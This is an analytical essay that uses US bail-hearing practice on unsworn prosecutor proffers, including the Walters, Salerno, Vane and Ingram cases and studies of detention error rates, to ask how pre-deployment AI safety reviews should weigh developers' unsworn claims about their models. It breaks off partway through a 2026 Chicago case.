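# Restricting an AI model on a developer's unsworn claims: what the bail-hearing standard implies for pre-deployment safety reviews

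## What a bail proffer is and what a pre-deployment review decides

In the United States, a judge can order an accused person held in jail before trial because release would endanger other people. The judge may decide within days of the arrest, without hearing any witnesses, based on a prosecutor's description of the evidence, which lawyers call a proffer. People who review a new AI model before its release can face a similar decision when they have little time, testing is unfinished, and most of what they know about the model comes from the company that built it. Bail rules don't apply to AI models, so the comparison is only an analogy, and it is useful only if it describes accurately what courts do.

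### A detention hearing in Illinois

The Illinois Appellate Court's *People v. Walters Jr* (2026) describes one such hearing. On the evening of Thanksgiving 2025, police answered a call about a domestic battery, surrounded a house, and took Lucas Walters into custody. Four days later, prosecutors charged him with possessing a weapon as a felon and petitioned the court to deny him release.

At the hearing the prosecutor told the judge what the evidence would show. Officers had seen Walters holding a gun as he entered the house, where his five-year-old child was. He had pointed the gun at a 16-year-old relative after an argument outside. He tried to leave by a second-story window, went back in when an officer told him to show his hands, and resisted handcuffing when he came out. Police then found a gun in the child's bedroom. Neither the officers nor the relative testified.

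Walters's lawyer replied that he denied having a gun, that he did not live in the house, and that nobody had seen him put anything in the bedroom. She asked the judge to release him with a GPS monitor, though she was unsure the monitoring program would accept a Michigan resident. The judge ruled that the State had met its burden by clear and convincing evidence and ordered Walters detained. The judge based the ruling on the officers' sighting of the gun, the threat to a minor, the attempt to get out of the window, and a criminal record that included fleeing the police.

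In May 2026, the defense returned with an officer's body-camera video that, it argued, showed Walters dropping a cell phone. His wife had written a letter to the same effect. The prosecutor responded with new information, saying that Walters could be heard shouting threats on a 911 call and that the gun from the bedroom matched the relative's description of a gun with distinctive blue features. The trial judge found the video dark and hard to see, and left the detention order in place. The Illinois Appellate Court affirmed in August, holding that the new evidence belonged in a different kind of hearing and adding that it would not have changed the result. By then, the order had stood for months on an account that no witness had sworn to in court. Whether Walters held a gun or a phone remains a question for trial.

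A proffer is a lawyer's unsworn statement to a court of what the evidence would show, made in place of testimony. In a case argued in September 1994, Quinlan, a Massachusetts trial judge, called it "an unsworn statement of facts" by the prosecutor. The chapter of federal law on bail, the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), expressly gives defendants the right to make proffers too. It does not expressly give prosecutors that right, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release And Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, an archived manual for its lawyers, lists appellate rulings that allow prosecutors to make them.

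The Illinois General Assembly's *Denial of pretrial release* writes the rule for both sides into statute. It also requires firmer material alongside the unsworn account. The State must verify (formally attest to) the petition that starts the process, and must give the defense the police reports in its possession and any witness statements on which the petition relies. Judges have not always accepted proffers. Quinlan called the one in the Massachusetts case "compelling" but struck it because the state's statute, unlike the federal one, did not mention proffers and the defendants had objected to a hearing with no witness to cross-examine.

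A bail proffer is made at a detention hearing, where the judge asks whether any conditions of release, such as a curfew or a ban on having firearms, would reasonably protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. If none would, the judge orders detention until trial. The judge does not decide guilt. When the Supreme Court upheld the federal system in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), it treated detention for dangerousness as regulation, not punishment. The government had made a detailed proffer, drawn largely from a court-ordered wiretap, and had also offered the testimony of two trial witnesses. The Court gave weight to the protections around the decision. Congress had limited detention to serious charges, defendants had a lawyer and could cross-examine any witness who appeared, the judge had to give written reasons, and a quick appeal was available. The Court therefore approved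 a whole procedure, of which the proffer was one part.

### Two clocks

Bail law has two separate deadlines, which short accounts often confuse, and one starts at arrest. When police arrest someone without a warrant, no judge has yet reviewed the grounds for the arrest. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida procedures that let a prosecutor's charge keep a person in jail for a month or more before any judge examined it. The Court held that a prosecutor's judgment alone cannot justify extended detention. A neutral judge must find probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a prudent person to believe that the suspect committed an offense. The judge may do this informally, on hearsay and written statements, with no defense lawyer present.

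*Gerstein* required the finding "promptly" but set no deadline. Sixteen years later, in *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court set the limit at 48 hours, weekends included, by five votes to four. The California county in that case did not count weekends or holidays, so a person arrested on a Thursday might wait until Monday, and the wait could reach seven days over Thanksgiving. After 48 hours, the government must prove an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance. A finding within 48 hours can still come too late if, for example, the police spent the time gathering evidence to justify an arrest they had already made.

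The other time limit governs the detention hearing. Under the United States Code, the judge must hold that hearing immediately upon the defendant's first appearance unless one side asks for more time. The government can obtain up to three days and the defendant up to five, not counting weekends and legal holidays, and a judge may allow longer for good cause. The defendant stays in custody meanwhile. A request by the government on a Thursday can move the hearing to the following Tuesday.

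Illinois allows less time. Its statute also calls for an immediate hearing, but if the judge grants a postponement, the hearing must take place within 48 hours of the first appearance for first-degree murder and for felonies from Class X, the most serious class, down to Class 3. The limit is 24 hours for Class 4 felonies and misdemeanors. The judge may release the defendant in the meantime. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3089*, a bill introduced in January 2026, would extend the 48-hour limit to 72 hours.

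So Illinois has two 48-hour limits, one constitutional and one statutory, which start at different moments, lead to different decisions, and have different consequences when missed. The government has the burden of explaining a late probable cause finding, but a late detention hearing may have little consequence for it. In *United States v. Montalvo-Murillo* (1990), a federal defendant had his detention hearing thirteen days after his arrest. The lower courts ordered his release because of the delay, although the trial court had found that no conditions would make release safe, and he fled. The U.S. Supreme Court held that missing the deadline does not take away the government's power to seek detention. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's case summary *People v. Cooper* (2025), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled similarly on a hearing held less than three hours late.

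This matters when applying the 48-hour deadline from *McLaughlin* to AI, because that deadline is for the easier question of whether there was reason to make the arrest. Deciding whether to keep holding the person requires a higher standard of proof, and federal courts have more time to make that decision.

### Reliability and the standard of proof

To detain someone on a proffer, a judge must find both that the proffer is reliable and that the case for detention meets the standard of proof. A common summary of the law mentions only reliability. A statement is reliable if there is good reason to believe it, given its source, basis and detail. The standard of proof applies to the decision and sets how sure the judge must be before acting. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described the standard's function as telling whoever finds the facts what "degree of confidence" society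 expects of them.

The Illinois statute keeps the two apart. One subsection lets either side present evidence by proffer "based upon reliable information". Another requires the State to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a standard above "more likely than not" and below "beyond reasonable doubt". For someone alleged to be dangerous, that case has three elements:

- the proof is evident, or the presumption great, that the defendant committed an offense on the statute's list;
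- the defendant poses a real and present threat to a person or the community;
- no conditions of release can mitigate that threat.

Federal law likewise relaxes the rules of evidence for the hearing but requires clear and convincing evidence of the facts that support a finding of danger.

If the judge in *Walters* had believed every word about the events of that night, the gun and the threat would have been beyond dispute, but the third element would still have been open, because a GPS monitor might have contained the danger. The courts decided that element largely on other facts: Walters was on probation at the time, had a record of fleeing the police, and lived in another state. Without them, an entirely believable proffer about the crime could have fallen short. Even allegations that would more than justify detention if true count for little if the prosecutor cannot say where they came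 from.

In federal bail hearings, the government must show danger by clear and convincing evidence but risk of flight only by a preponderance, which means more likely than not, according to the U.S. Department of Justice manual. The same proffer can therefore be enough to hold someone as a flight risk but not as a danger.

The distinction between whether a claim is reliable and whether it justifies a restriction applies fairly easily to AI. A developer may report that its model helped testers break into a computer network. Even if the report is detailed, candid and correct, releasing the model might not seriously endanger the public, or a narrower release might contain the danger. A reviewer who has asked only whether the developer is telling the truth still has to decide whether to restrict the model.

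### What a pre-deployment review decides

In a pre-deployment review, the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator examines an AI model before its release. The review helps decide whether to release the model to everyone, limit the release (for instance, to vetted customers only or with some functions switched off), or delay it until the developer has run more tests or built stronger safeguards. Depending on the law, the developer alone may make this decision, or a government may be able to impose it.

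These outcomes roughly match a bail judge's options of release, release on conditions, and detention. Under federal bail law, a judge who finds unconditional release inadequate must choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably protect the public, and may detain the defendant only if no conditions would. A pre-deployment review need not follow that order, but a reviewer who recommends delay should at least be able to explain why a limited release would not be enough.

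The developer supplies most of the material. It can report how the model performed on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It can also describe the safeguards and how well they held when testers tried to get around them, and disclose failures its staff noticed during training. Much of this may later appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. An unsworn statement from the developer to a reviewer about what the model can do, called a developer proffer here, resembles the prosecutor's account in *Walters*. Unlike a bail judge, who cannot rerun the events behind an arrest, a reviewer with access to the model can repeat a test.

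Days may matter because some releases are hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), anyone can copy them, and no later order will bring the copies back. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but users may do harm before then. Careful testing can easily take longer than the time left before a planned launch, in which case the reviewer must rely on the developer's account or ask for a delay.

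When a release is delayed, the developer loses revenue, and users go without a tool that some would have put to good use, including people who repair security flaws. *Gerstein* listed the harms of wrongful detention as a lost job, lost income and damaged family ties. A late launch harms the developer much less, which is one reason the courts' standard of proof may not be right for AI.

The most important difference between the two settings is that a prosecutor asks the court to restrict someone else, while a developer describes its own product and would be the one restricted. The defendant is in court with a lawyer, has good reason to dispute exaggerations, and often knows facts that the prosecutor does not. A developer usually wants to release its model, so its admission that the model is dangerous may deserve more trust than its assurance that the model is safe.

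This also reverses the error that the procedure has to catch. At a bail hearing, a defense lawyer can challenge a prosecutor who overstates the danger. In a pre-deployment review, the developer is more likely to understate it, and the people best placed to notice often work for that developer. The U.S. Supreme Court would not let prosecutors decide for themselves whether their evidence justified holding a suspect, because that decision needs someone who isn't involved in pursuing the case. A developer that reviews its own model and then decides whether to release it both produces the evidence and judges it, with no opposing party to object.

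## How judges test an unsworn proffer

The federal bail statute expressly mentions only defendants' proffers, so defendants have argued since the 1980s that Congress ruled out proffers by prosecutors. Every federal appeals court that has decided the question has disagreed. But the courts also left judges free to reject a weak proffer or demand a witness, and allowing prosecutors to use proffers is hard to defend without that freedom.

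### Why prosecutors may use proffers

Courts allow unsworn proffers mainly to save time. In *United States v. Martir* (1986), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reasoned that a detention hearing takes place before either side has gathered all its evidence, and that Congress wanted informal proof at that stage. Congress had also modeled the procedure on a District of Columbia bail law under which prosecutors already made proffers. The court was cautious in its approval, saying only that the government should "usually" be able to use some type of proffer in cases about risk of flight.

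Ten years later, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Smith* (1996) applied the same reasoning to a defendant whom the trial judge had found dangerous. Prosecutors said that several witnesses would describe how Gerald Smith shot a rival drug dealer in the head, but they called none of them. The appeals judges relied on the history of the D.C. law. Courts normally presume that a legislature accepts their interpretation of a law's wording when it reenacts that wording, so the judges said the government's right to go on using proffers "literally goes without saying." Smith also invoked his constitutional right to confront his accusers, but the judges replied that at a detention hearing this right does not cover witnesses who do not testify.

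The Fourth Circuit answered the argument from the statute's wording most fully in *United States v. Vane* (2024). FBI agents searched the home of Russell Vane, a data engineer who worked for the government, and found castor beans, laboratory equipment, and a handwritten recipe for extracting the poison ricin from the beans. An agent testified about these finds and was cross-examined. Prosecutors then added by proffer that Vane kept 23 firearms at home, had packed bags of emergency supplies, sent his own obituary to a website, and written out a plan to fake his suicide.

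Vane objected to the government's proffer. The statute's sentence on proffers mentions only defendants, but the court pointed out that the same sentence gives them the right to call and cross-examine witnesses. If the omission barred the government from making proffers, it would also bar the government from calling witnesses, which the court considered absurd. The statute also refers to "information" at these hearings, a broader word than "evidence."

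The Fourth Circuit stressed that a prosecutor who uses a proffer must still meet the full standard of proof, and that the judge may ask for more than the proffer. It also thought the government had probably justified Vane's detention without the proffer. The case is therefore better authority on whether proffers are allowed than on how much a proffer can prove alone.

State courts have mostly reached similar results under their own laws. Justia's *New Mexico ex rel. Torrez v. Whitaker* (2018) summarizes a ruling by New Mexico's highest court that judges should consider how much the information proves, not its technical form. Under that ruling, credible proffers will usually be enough, but a judge may find one insufficient in a particular case. The California Supreme Court considered whether prosecutors could rely on a proffer to deny bail to John Harris. It held unanimously that judges may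 detain someone on evidence that would be inadmissible at trial, according to the legal blog At the Lectern's *No-bail detention can be based on evidence not admissible at trial* (2024). The Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court tightens rules for pretrial detention* (2024) reports that the court also found the evidence against Harris too weak.

In 1994, Quinlan struck a proffer that no witness supported, which made Massachusetts look like an exception. But a 2010 Massachusetts decision upheld detention on reliable evidence without any testimony, according to Midpage's case digest, *State ex rel. Torrez v. Whitaker* (2018).

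### Six steps for testing a proffer

These courts did not issue a checklist, but their rulings together suggest an order in which a judge can test a proffer:

1. Identify who observed each important fact.
2. Find out how the prosecutor learned of it.
3. Check whether the account has enough detail for someone to contradict it.
4. Ask what documents, recordings or physical evidence support it.
5. Ask whether the defense disputes it, and on what basis.
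6. If doubt remains about a fact that could change the outcome, call a witness.

### Tracing the account to an observer

The proffer that Quinlan struck shows why a judge should begin by asking who saw what. Prosecutors wanted to detain two brothers, Eric and Tim Mathis, and told the judge about a shooting at Dale Duntin's home. Duntin saw Tim approach, heard him threaten to come in, and shut the door. Seconds later, a bullet came through it. Other witnesses saw Tim run away and described a rifle. The prosecutor mentioned no one who saw him fire. The evidence strongly suggests that he did, but a shorter proffer might have said only that witnesses identified Tim as the gunman, and the judge would not have known that this was an inference.

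The next step is to find out how the information reached the prosecutor. In the Mathis case it came from police reports, photographs, criminal records, grand jury testimony, and conversations with the police, the brothers' father and a neighborhood association. These sources varied in quality. A police sergeant had personally compared a sawed-off rifle with two wooden stocks from Eric's bedroom, and thought the cut and the grain matched. Duntin's account reached the prosecutor through the police, and the prosecutor did not put the police reports into evidence. The association's representatives, whom the prosecutor did not name, declined to come to court but wanted the judge to know that the family had made the neighborhood worse. The judge could not find out what, if anything, they had seen. Quinlan found the proffer compelling as a whole, but a judge who treats such a proffer as a whole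 will trust some parts too much and others too little.

Retelling also loses information about how well the observer could see. Schwelb, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court, described a 1998 hearing about two masked men who had shot at a third man as he hid under a car. An eyewitness told the police that one gunman's mask fell off, and picked out a photograph of Jabbar Pope. Only a detective testified. On cross-examination, he said he did not know what the lighting was like where the mask fell and had not asked how long the witness saw the man's face. The identification depended on these facts, but a summary could have left them out and still accurately said that an eyewitness had recognized Pope.

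### Detail and support

In *Martir*, prosecutors told the judge they would prove that Godofredo Martir ran a heroin network, employed its members and owned the shop where it made its sales, but they did not say how they would prove it. The Second Circuit observed that they had cited no tapes, documents or photographs, had supplied no affidavit, and had stated their case "in the most general and conclusory terms." This left Martir's lawyer with little to challenge beyond the conclusion. Detail gives the defense something to contradict and the judge something to check, though it does not make an allegation true. The court still upheld the detention, for reasons that had more to do with the defense than with the proffer.

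The evidence was much fuller in the First Circuit's *United States v. Acevedo-Ramos* (1985). The government accused Hector Acevedo of planning a diamond robbery and asked to detain him because he might obstruct justice. An FBI agent said that Acevedo had once tried to buy a police file on a murder from an undercover officer, intending to find and kill the witnesses. As evidence, the agent listed the officer's testimony, recordings of Acevedo's voice, and photographs of the exchange, which he had brought with him. Two juries had failed to reach a verdict on that charge, but the agent said the FBI had information that Acevedo had bribed jurors.

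The agent also described a jewelry store burglary in which a participant's statement closely matched the victim's. The match is good corroboration because a burglar and the victim would be unlikely to invent the same story together. The court concluded that the evidence was clear and convincing. However, the agent had testified under oath and defense lawyers had cross-examined him, so the case is about hearsay, meaning a witness's report of what other people said. A lawyer's unsworn summary deserves somewhat less trust, but later courts have applied the case's reasoning to both.

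Judge Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion and later joined the Supreme Court, said that well-kept records may be more reliable than some live testimony, such as an eyewitness's account of a road accident on a foggy night. The test is whether the material gives a judge a reason to believe the allegation that does not depend on the person making it.

### What the defense says in reply

Martir lost largely because his lawyer "did not challenge the proffer in any way." The Second Circuit held that the trial judge could accept a vague account if no one challenged it. The court called the case "a close one" even under the lower standard for risk of flight, and declined to say whether the same proffer could have proved danger.

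Acevedo's lawyers cross-examined the agent, but the government refused to name its witnesses, saying they might be killed. The First Circuit said the defense could have asked the judge to listen to the tapes or read the interview records privately. It said such private review should be very unusual and used only when the defendant already knows the gist of the evidence, but that it protects a defendant better than no check at all. The court counted Acevedo's failure to ask for it against him.

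A defendant who wants the judge to call the government's witnesses may need to offer more than a denial. In *United States v. Cabrera-Ortigoza* (2000), a bank fraud case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, the judge wanted a counter-proffer describing "in reasonable detail" what other witnesses would say. Without something credible that called the government's account into question, he saw no need to make anyone testify. This requirement keeps hearings short, but it is hard to meet for a defendant who has been in jail for a few days and may not know who the witnesses are. An innocent person who was somewhere else may have little to offer at first except a denial. Cabrera-Ortigoza lost the argument about proffers but still got bail, because the government failed to show a serious risk of flight.

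This step works poorly for AI. A pre-deployment review usually has no opposing party, so the reviewer can infer very little when no one objects to a developer's proffer.

### When to call a witness

In *United States v. Hammond* (1999), a judge in Maryland's federal district court refused to rely on a proffer alone. Two Baltimore police officers had set out to arrest Donte Hammond for loitering. The prosecutor said they would testify that he ran away and, during the chase, took a handgun from his waistband and dropped it. Hammond had felony convictions, so it was a federal crime for him to have a gun. The prosecutor offered no other evidence that the gun was his.

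The case for detention depended heavily on that one allegation, which bore on both Hammond's guilt and the danger he posed. The judge invited the government to call an officer and postponed the hearing by a day. Prosecutors agreed, but returned with only a photocopy of an officer's written statement. They said their supervisors considered live testimony unnecessary. The photocopy added no independent support for the officers' story. The judge ordered the government to produce at least one of the officers.

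Under his ruling, a proffer with "ample and substantial corroboration" can justify detention without a witness. The uncorroborated word of one or two officers about a single act deserves limited weight, and a judge should hear testimony before detaining anyone on it. When prosecutors accused him of distrusting the police, he answered that the problem was "not its source but rather its lack of corroboration." The Fourth Circuit later reversed in Hammond's case on other grounds, but its *Vane* opinion confirms that judges may insist on more than a proffer.

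Under Quinlan's reading of Massachusetts law, once a defendant objected to a proffer, prosecutors had to call a witness or show good cause for not doing so. The witness could still repeat what others had said if the testimony showed why those statements were reliable. In federal court, the judge decides whether to require more than a proffer. In *Acevedo-Ramos*, the First Circuit described this as "selectively insisting" on the underlying evidence where its accuracy is in question. A judge who uses that power well will spend the available time on the few facts that are in doubt and would decide the outcome.

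### *State v. Ingram*

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Amed Ingram* (2017) shows how judges test a proffer that consists mainly of forms. Police arrested Ingram at 1:08 a.m. on January 1, 2017, about an hour after the state's new bail law took effect. They charged him with four firearms offenses, alleging that an officer had seen him with a loaded .45 caliber handgun whose identifying marks were defaced.

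At the detention hearing, the prosecutor called no witness and submitted five documents:

- the complaint, which listed the charges;
- an officer's affidavit of probable cause;
- a preliminary incident report;
- a risk assessment by the court's pretrial services staff;
- Ingram's criminal history.

The affidavit contained almost no detail. For one count it stated only that Ingram "was found to be in possession of a handgun," and for another that he had "no lawful purpose." The officer wrote "officer observations" where the form asked how the police knew. The preliminary report added that two officers had seen the offense and that police had recovered spent shell casings. The other documents were much stronger. Ingram had five convictions for serious offenses and had missed court five times. The risk assessment scored him six out of six for both failing to appear and new criminal activity.

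Ingram's lawyer objected that the new law required a live witness to establish probable cause, and asked for release with electronic monitoring. The judge overruled the objection and ordered Ingram detained, relying particularly on the risk assessment. On appeal, Ingram also argued that jailing someone without producing a witness violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The American Civil Liberties Union supported him, arguing that hearsay nobody can test should not by itself justify detention.

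The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Ingram. The state law, like the federal one, lets a defendant cross-examine witnesses "who appear," which does not oblige the prosecutor to call any. Everyone accepted that documents could help prove the need for detention by clear and convincing evidence, so it would be strange to require a live witness for probable cause, a much lower standard. A grand jury could also have indicted Ingram on hearsay with no defense lawyer present, and the prosecutor would then not have had to show probable cause at the hearing.

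On due process, the court weighed the defendant's liberty, the risk of error and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. It noted that there were more than 10,000 detention hearings a year, and that bringing a witness to each would strain the courts, the police, prosecutors and public defenders. The court concluded that neither the statute nor due process requires live testimony at every hearing.

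The court also held that a trial judge who is dissatisfied with a proffer may require direct testimony, and that the prosecutor must then produce it reasonably promptly because the defendant stays in jail in the meantime. A grand jury had by then indicted Ingram, so the outcome did not depend on whether the proffer in his case had been good enough, but the court addressed the question anyway. One charge required proof that he meant to use the gun against a person or property, and the documents contained almost nothing about his intent. The affidavit mostly repeated the wording of the criminal statutes. For both reasons, the trial judge could properly have demanded a witness. The court wrote that future affidavits should give facts in narrative form and explain how the officer knew them.

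Within hours of the arrest, the officer had written a better account, a three-paragraph description of what he saw, but the prosecution did not disclose it until after the hearing. The court did not suggest that he had tried to hide it. New Jersey's rules now require prosecutors to hand over such reports before the hearing. For a reviewer short on time, asking for the notes behind a summary may be quicker than finding a witness and more useful than requesting another summary.

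### The safeguards around a proffer

Courts do not rely on the reliability test alone. Several other protections surround it:

- A neutral judge, not the prosecutor, decides whether the evidence is enough.
- The defendant has a lawyer, whom the court appoints if the defendant cannot pay for one.
- The defense may cross-examine any witness who appears and present evidence of its own.
- A judge who orders detention must give written findings and reasons.
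- The judge may reopen the hearing when new information has a material bearing on the decision.
- A higher court can review the order.
- The prosecutor owes the court a duty of candor and may not knowingly misstate the facts.

When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the federal bail law in *Salerno*, it relied on most of this list, along with the clear and convincing standard and the factors judges must consider. It said these procedures were designed to make predictions of danger more accurate and went far beyond what it had required for the brief detention in *Gerstein*.

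Salerno had challenged the law as a whole, so the Court needed to find only that the law's procedures were adequate for at least some defendants. It did not decide whether a proffer alone could justify detention. The D.C. Circuit held in *Smith* that it could, finding it enough that Smith had a lawyer, could testify, and could proffer the testimony of others. It added that the law limits how long a defendant can wait for trial. On this reasoning, an unsworn account is acceptable because of these protections, so the rulings would not support a pre-deployment review that accepted developer proffers without comparable ones.

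Some of the safeguards are weaker in practice than they appear. Reopening a hearing depends on someone finding new information, which is hard to do from jail. The federal statute also requires that the party asking to reopen did not know the information at the first hearing. A judge who reopens a case may still reach the same result, as the Illinois judge did after watching the video in Lucas Walters's case.

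Appeals are slow, and appeals courts often defer to the trial judge. In *Martir*, the Second Circuit reviewed the trial judge's finding only for clear error, and it affirmed the order while saying that he should have explained himself better. Jabbar Pope, whose alleged part in the shooting rested on a detective's secondhand account, won his appeal, but by then he had spent seven months in jail. Schwelb explained that probable cause and the brutality of the crime did not show by clear and convincing evidence that Pope himself was dangerous, especially as his only conviction had been expunged.

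The duty of candor forbids prosecutors to lie, but a prosecutor who unknowingly repeats an error in a police report has not breached it. Disputes can also arise over what a lawyer left out. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Salerno*, complained that the government had not told the U.S. Supreme Court the whole story about Vincent Cafaro, Salerno's co-defendant. Prosecutors had described Cafaro as a "captain" in a crime family and had him detained as a danger to the public. While the case was on its way to the Court, he became an informant, and the government agreed to his release on a $1 million bond. According to Marshall, the government told the justices in its brief only that Cafaro was out temporarily for medical treatment and was still subject to the detention order. Developers' employees generally owe reviewers no equivalent professional duty, unless a law or contract creates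 one.

### Do proffers protect weak evidence?

Critics of proffers argue that prosecutors can shield a weak witness from cross-examination because they choose who appears. Hammond's lawyer called his case a "dropsy" case, one in which the police say a suspect dropped something illegal and no other evidence supports their account. The lawyer argued that the seriousness of the charge made testimony more necessary, because a judge who believed the officers would almost certainly detain Hammond. Quinlan accepted a broader version of the argument, writing that a presumptively innocent person facing jail has a right to a meaningful hearing and that a prosecutor's recital does not provide one. Breyer also acknowledged in *Acevedo-Ramos* that it is hard to see how a right to cross-examine can mean much when the witness never appears.

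Courts usually reply that requiring witnesses would turn detention hearings into "mini-trials," which Congress did not want and which might also hurt defendants. The Fourth Circuit noted in *Vane* that people would stay in jail while the government found and prepared its witnesses. To support its estimate of the burden, the New Jersey Supreme Court cited figures from the first half of 2017, when prosecutors asked for detention in 7,824 cases and courts held 5,548 hearings.

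The defense in *State of New Jersey v. Amed Ingram* (2017) argued that thin proffers would cause more mini-trials, because defendants would subpoena witnesses to contradict the proffers. The New Jersey Appellate Division, whose ruling the state's highest court later affirmed, answered that it trusted trial judges to manage their hearings. It also warned prosecutors that relying on "the thinnest reeds of support" could lead a judge to demand more evidence or refuse detention.

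The reply about mini-trials is a good argument against requiring a witness in every case, but a much weaker one in a case like Hammond's, where one officer could have testified briefly about a single event. Ingram's lawyers also said that prosecutors in the District of Columbia routinely call a witness to establish probable cause. The New Jersey Supreme Court could not say whether that was true, but if it is, some live testimony is practical even in a busy system.

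The Fourth Circuit argued differently in *Vane*, doubting that a witness would be more reliable than a proffer when the rules of evidence apply to neither. It noted that the FBI agent had not known when the traces of ricin got onto Vane's glassware or how toxic they were. But the agent admitted this on the witness stand, just as the detective in Pope's case revealed on cross-examination how little he knew about the identification. The judge learned where each man's evidence was weak, even though testifying in person did not make it more reliable. A prosecutor summarizing the same evidence would have had little reason to mention the weaknesses.

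## How often fast detention decisions are wrong

Nobody knows how often judges who detain people on a proffer are wrong. They can err by detaining someone who would have done no harm, or by releasing someone who then commits a serious crime. Mistaken releases often come to light when the police arrest the person again, but mistaken detentions leave almost no evidence, because people in jail can't show how they would have behaved outside.

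Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, call judges' decisions to detain "largely unfalsifiable." They compare the problem to that of a bank, which learns whether a borrower will repay only if it makes the loan. They add that the press reports terrible crimes by released defendants but rarely covers people who lose their jobs or homes because of an unnecessary detention. Political pressure therefore tends to favor more detention.

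A bad outcome doesn't always mean that the judge decided badly. Under bail law, judges assess how dangerous a person is, which is a matter of probability, so some people they properly detain would have done no harm if released.

A reviewer who restricts an AI model faces the same gap in the evidence. If someone uses a released model in an attack, investigators may be able to trace the attack to it, but nobody finds out what the public would have done with a model the reviewer held back. Laboratory tests can measure what the restricted model can do, but not how many people would have misused it or whether others would have used it to repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

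### When judges refused to detain

New Mexico lets a judge detain anyone charged with a felony if the prosecutor proves by clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous. In the county that includes Albuquerque, judges have recently granted about half of prosecutors' requests. The requests they didn't grant give researchers a rare chance to see what happens to people whom prosecutors considered too dangerous to release.

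Moore and colleagues studied 15,134 felony defendants arrested there between July 2017 and June 2021 who were free for at least part of the time before trial. Prosecutors had asked judges to detain 1,411 of them, and the judges had refused. The table shows the new charges each group faced for crimes during the pretrial period.

| New charge before trial | All released defendants | Released despite a request to detain |
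|---|---|---|
| None | 12,388 (82%) | 1,097 (78%) |
| Nonviolent misdemeanor | 744 (5%) | 75 (5%) |
| Nonviolent felony | 1,252 (8%) | 139 (10%) |
| Violent misdemeanor | 295 (2%) | 39 (3%) |
| Violent felony | 455 (3%) | 61 (4%) |
| Total | 15,134 | 1,411 |

On these figures, the judges would have had to detain about 23 more people to prevent one violent felony charge, or about 14 to prevent one violent charge of any kind. The people prosecutors had wanted to detain did only slightly worse than released defendants in general.

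The 78 percent figure isn't the error rate for actual detentions, because it comes from 1,411 cases in which judges turned the prosecutors down. The people they did detain may well have been more dangerous, and Moore and colleagues say they don't know what share of detained people are dangerous. Many released defendants were also under supervision, which may have prevented some crimes. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the same people would have done without supervision, but it is more useful for bail law, under which judges must decide whether conditions of release would be enough.

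New charges are also an imperfect measure of crime, so the 1,411 may have committed more or fewer violent crimes than they were charged with. Moore and colleagues cite survey estimates that the police learn of only 52 percent of aggravated assaults, 47 percent of robberies, and 34 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. But in a Los Angeles study, fewer than a third of pretrial rearrests led to a new conviction, though some of those cases were still pending.

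### What detention itself does

Judges differ in how readily they detain people, and some courts assign bail cases to judges roughly at random, so two similar defendants may have different outcomes only because they came before different judges. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used these differences between judges to estimate the effects of detention.

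Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduced both crime before trial and missed court dates, so it prevents some of the harm that judges worry about. It had no detectable effect on future crime. It also made conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and they argue that detention weakens a defendant's position in plea bargaining. There was some evidence that it reduced formal employment. Their results apply mostly to borderline defendants, whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient one would release, and much less to people whom every judge would detain.

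Convictions are an unreliable way to judge afterward whether detention decisions were wrong. As the finding on guilty pleas suggests, the detention may have helped cause the conviction. A guilty person may also have posed little danger while awaiting trial.

Reviewers of AI models can't easily copy this method, because there are too few models and nobody assigns them at random to strict and lenient reviewers.

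### Requests with little evidence

Some detentions are questionable because prosecutors gave little reason for them. Over ten weeks in late 2018 and early 2019, volunteers for a University of Chicago law clinic watched 170 federal bail hearings in Chicago. The clinic's directors described the results to a House subcommittee in Siegler and Zunkel (2019), *Written Statement of Alison Siegler*.

At a defendant's first appearance, a federal prosecutor may ask the judge to hold the person until a full detention hearing, but only on one of seven grounds, such as a charge of violent crime or a serious risk of flight. During the first seven weeks of the project, prosecutors sought detention in 80 percent of cases. In about 95 percent of those, they cited none of the seven grounds. They cited an ordinary risk of flight in about 60 percent of cases but offered evidence for it in only one.

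These figures show how little a prosecutor may need to offer when neither the judge nor the defense asks for more. They don't show that prosecutors said anything false, or that most of the defendants should have gone free. In many cases a valid ground existed but the prosecutor didn't cite it, and in others there was none. The clinic was also campaigning to change the law. Siegler and Zunkel report only the first seven weeks because, they say, courtroom practice improved after the clinic trained defense lawyers in bail law in January 2019.

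Siegler and Zunkel also compared federal districts. The five that released the fewest defendants let out about 20 percent on average, and the five that released the most let out about 70 percent. Defendants missed court at almost the same rate in both groups, 1.44 and 1.37 percent. Rearrest rates were very low in both groups but higher in the lenient districts, at 1.04 percent compared with 0.59 percent in the strict ones, although Siegler and Zunkel conclude that less detention brings no increase in reoffending. The comparison is rough because the strict group includes two districts on the Mexican border, whose cases probably differ from those in Hawaii or Guam.

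### An account that changed within hours

None of these studies measures how often a proffer turns out to be false. The only evidence on that comes from individual cases, and one of the most revealing took place in Chicago in June 2026.

On June 9, undercover agents from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) arranged to buy guns, and several people tried to rob them. Two suspects, Amir Fagan and Demond Edwards, were shot. The ATF brought in the FBI to investigate independently. In a sworn affidavit, an FBI agent identified Fagan and Edwards as two of the robbers and accused a third man, Chashonn Toney, of assaulting a federal officer. The agent relied partly on video and partly on what ATF agents had told investigators.

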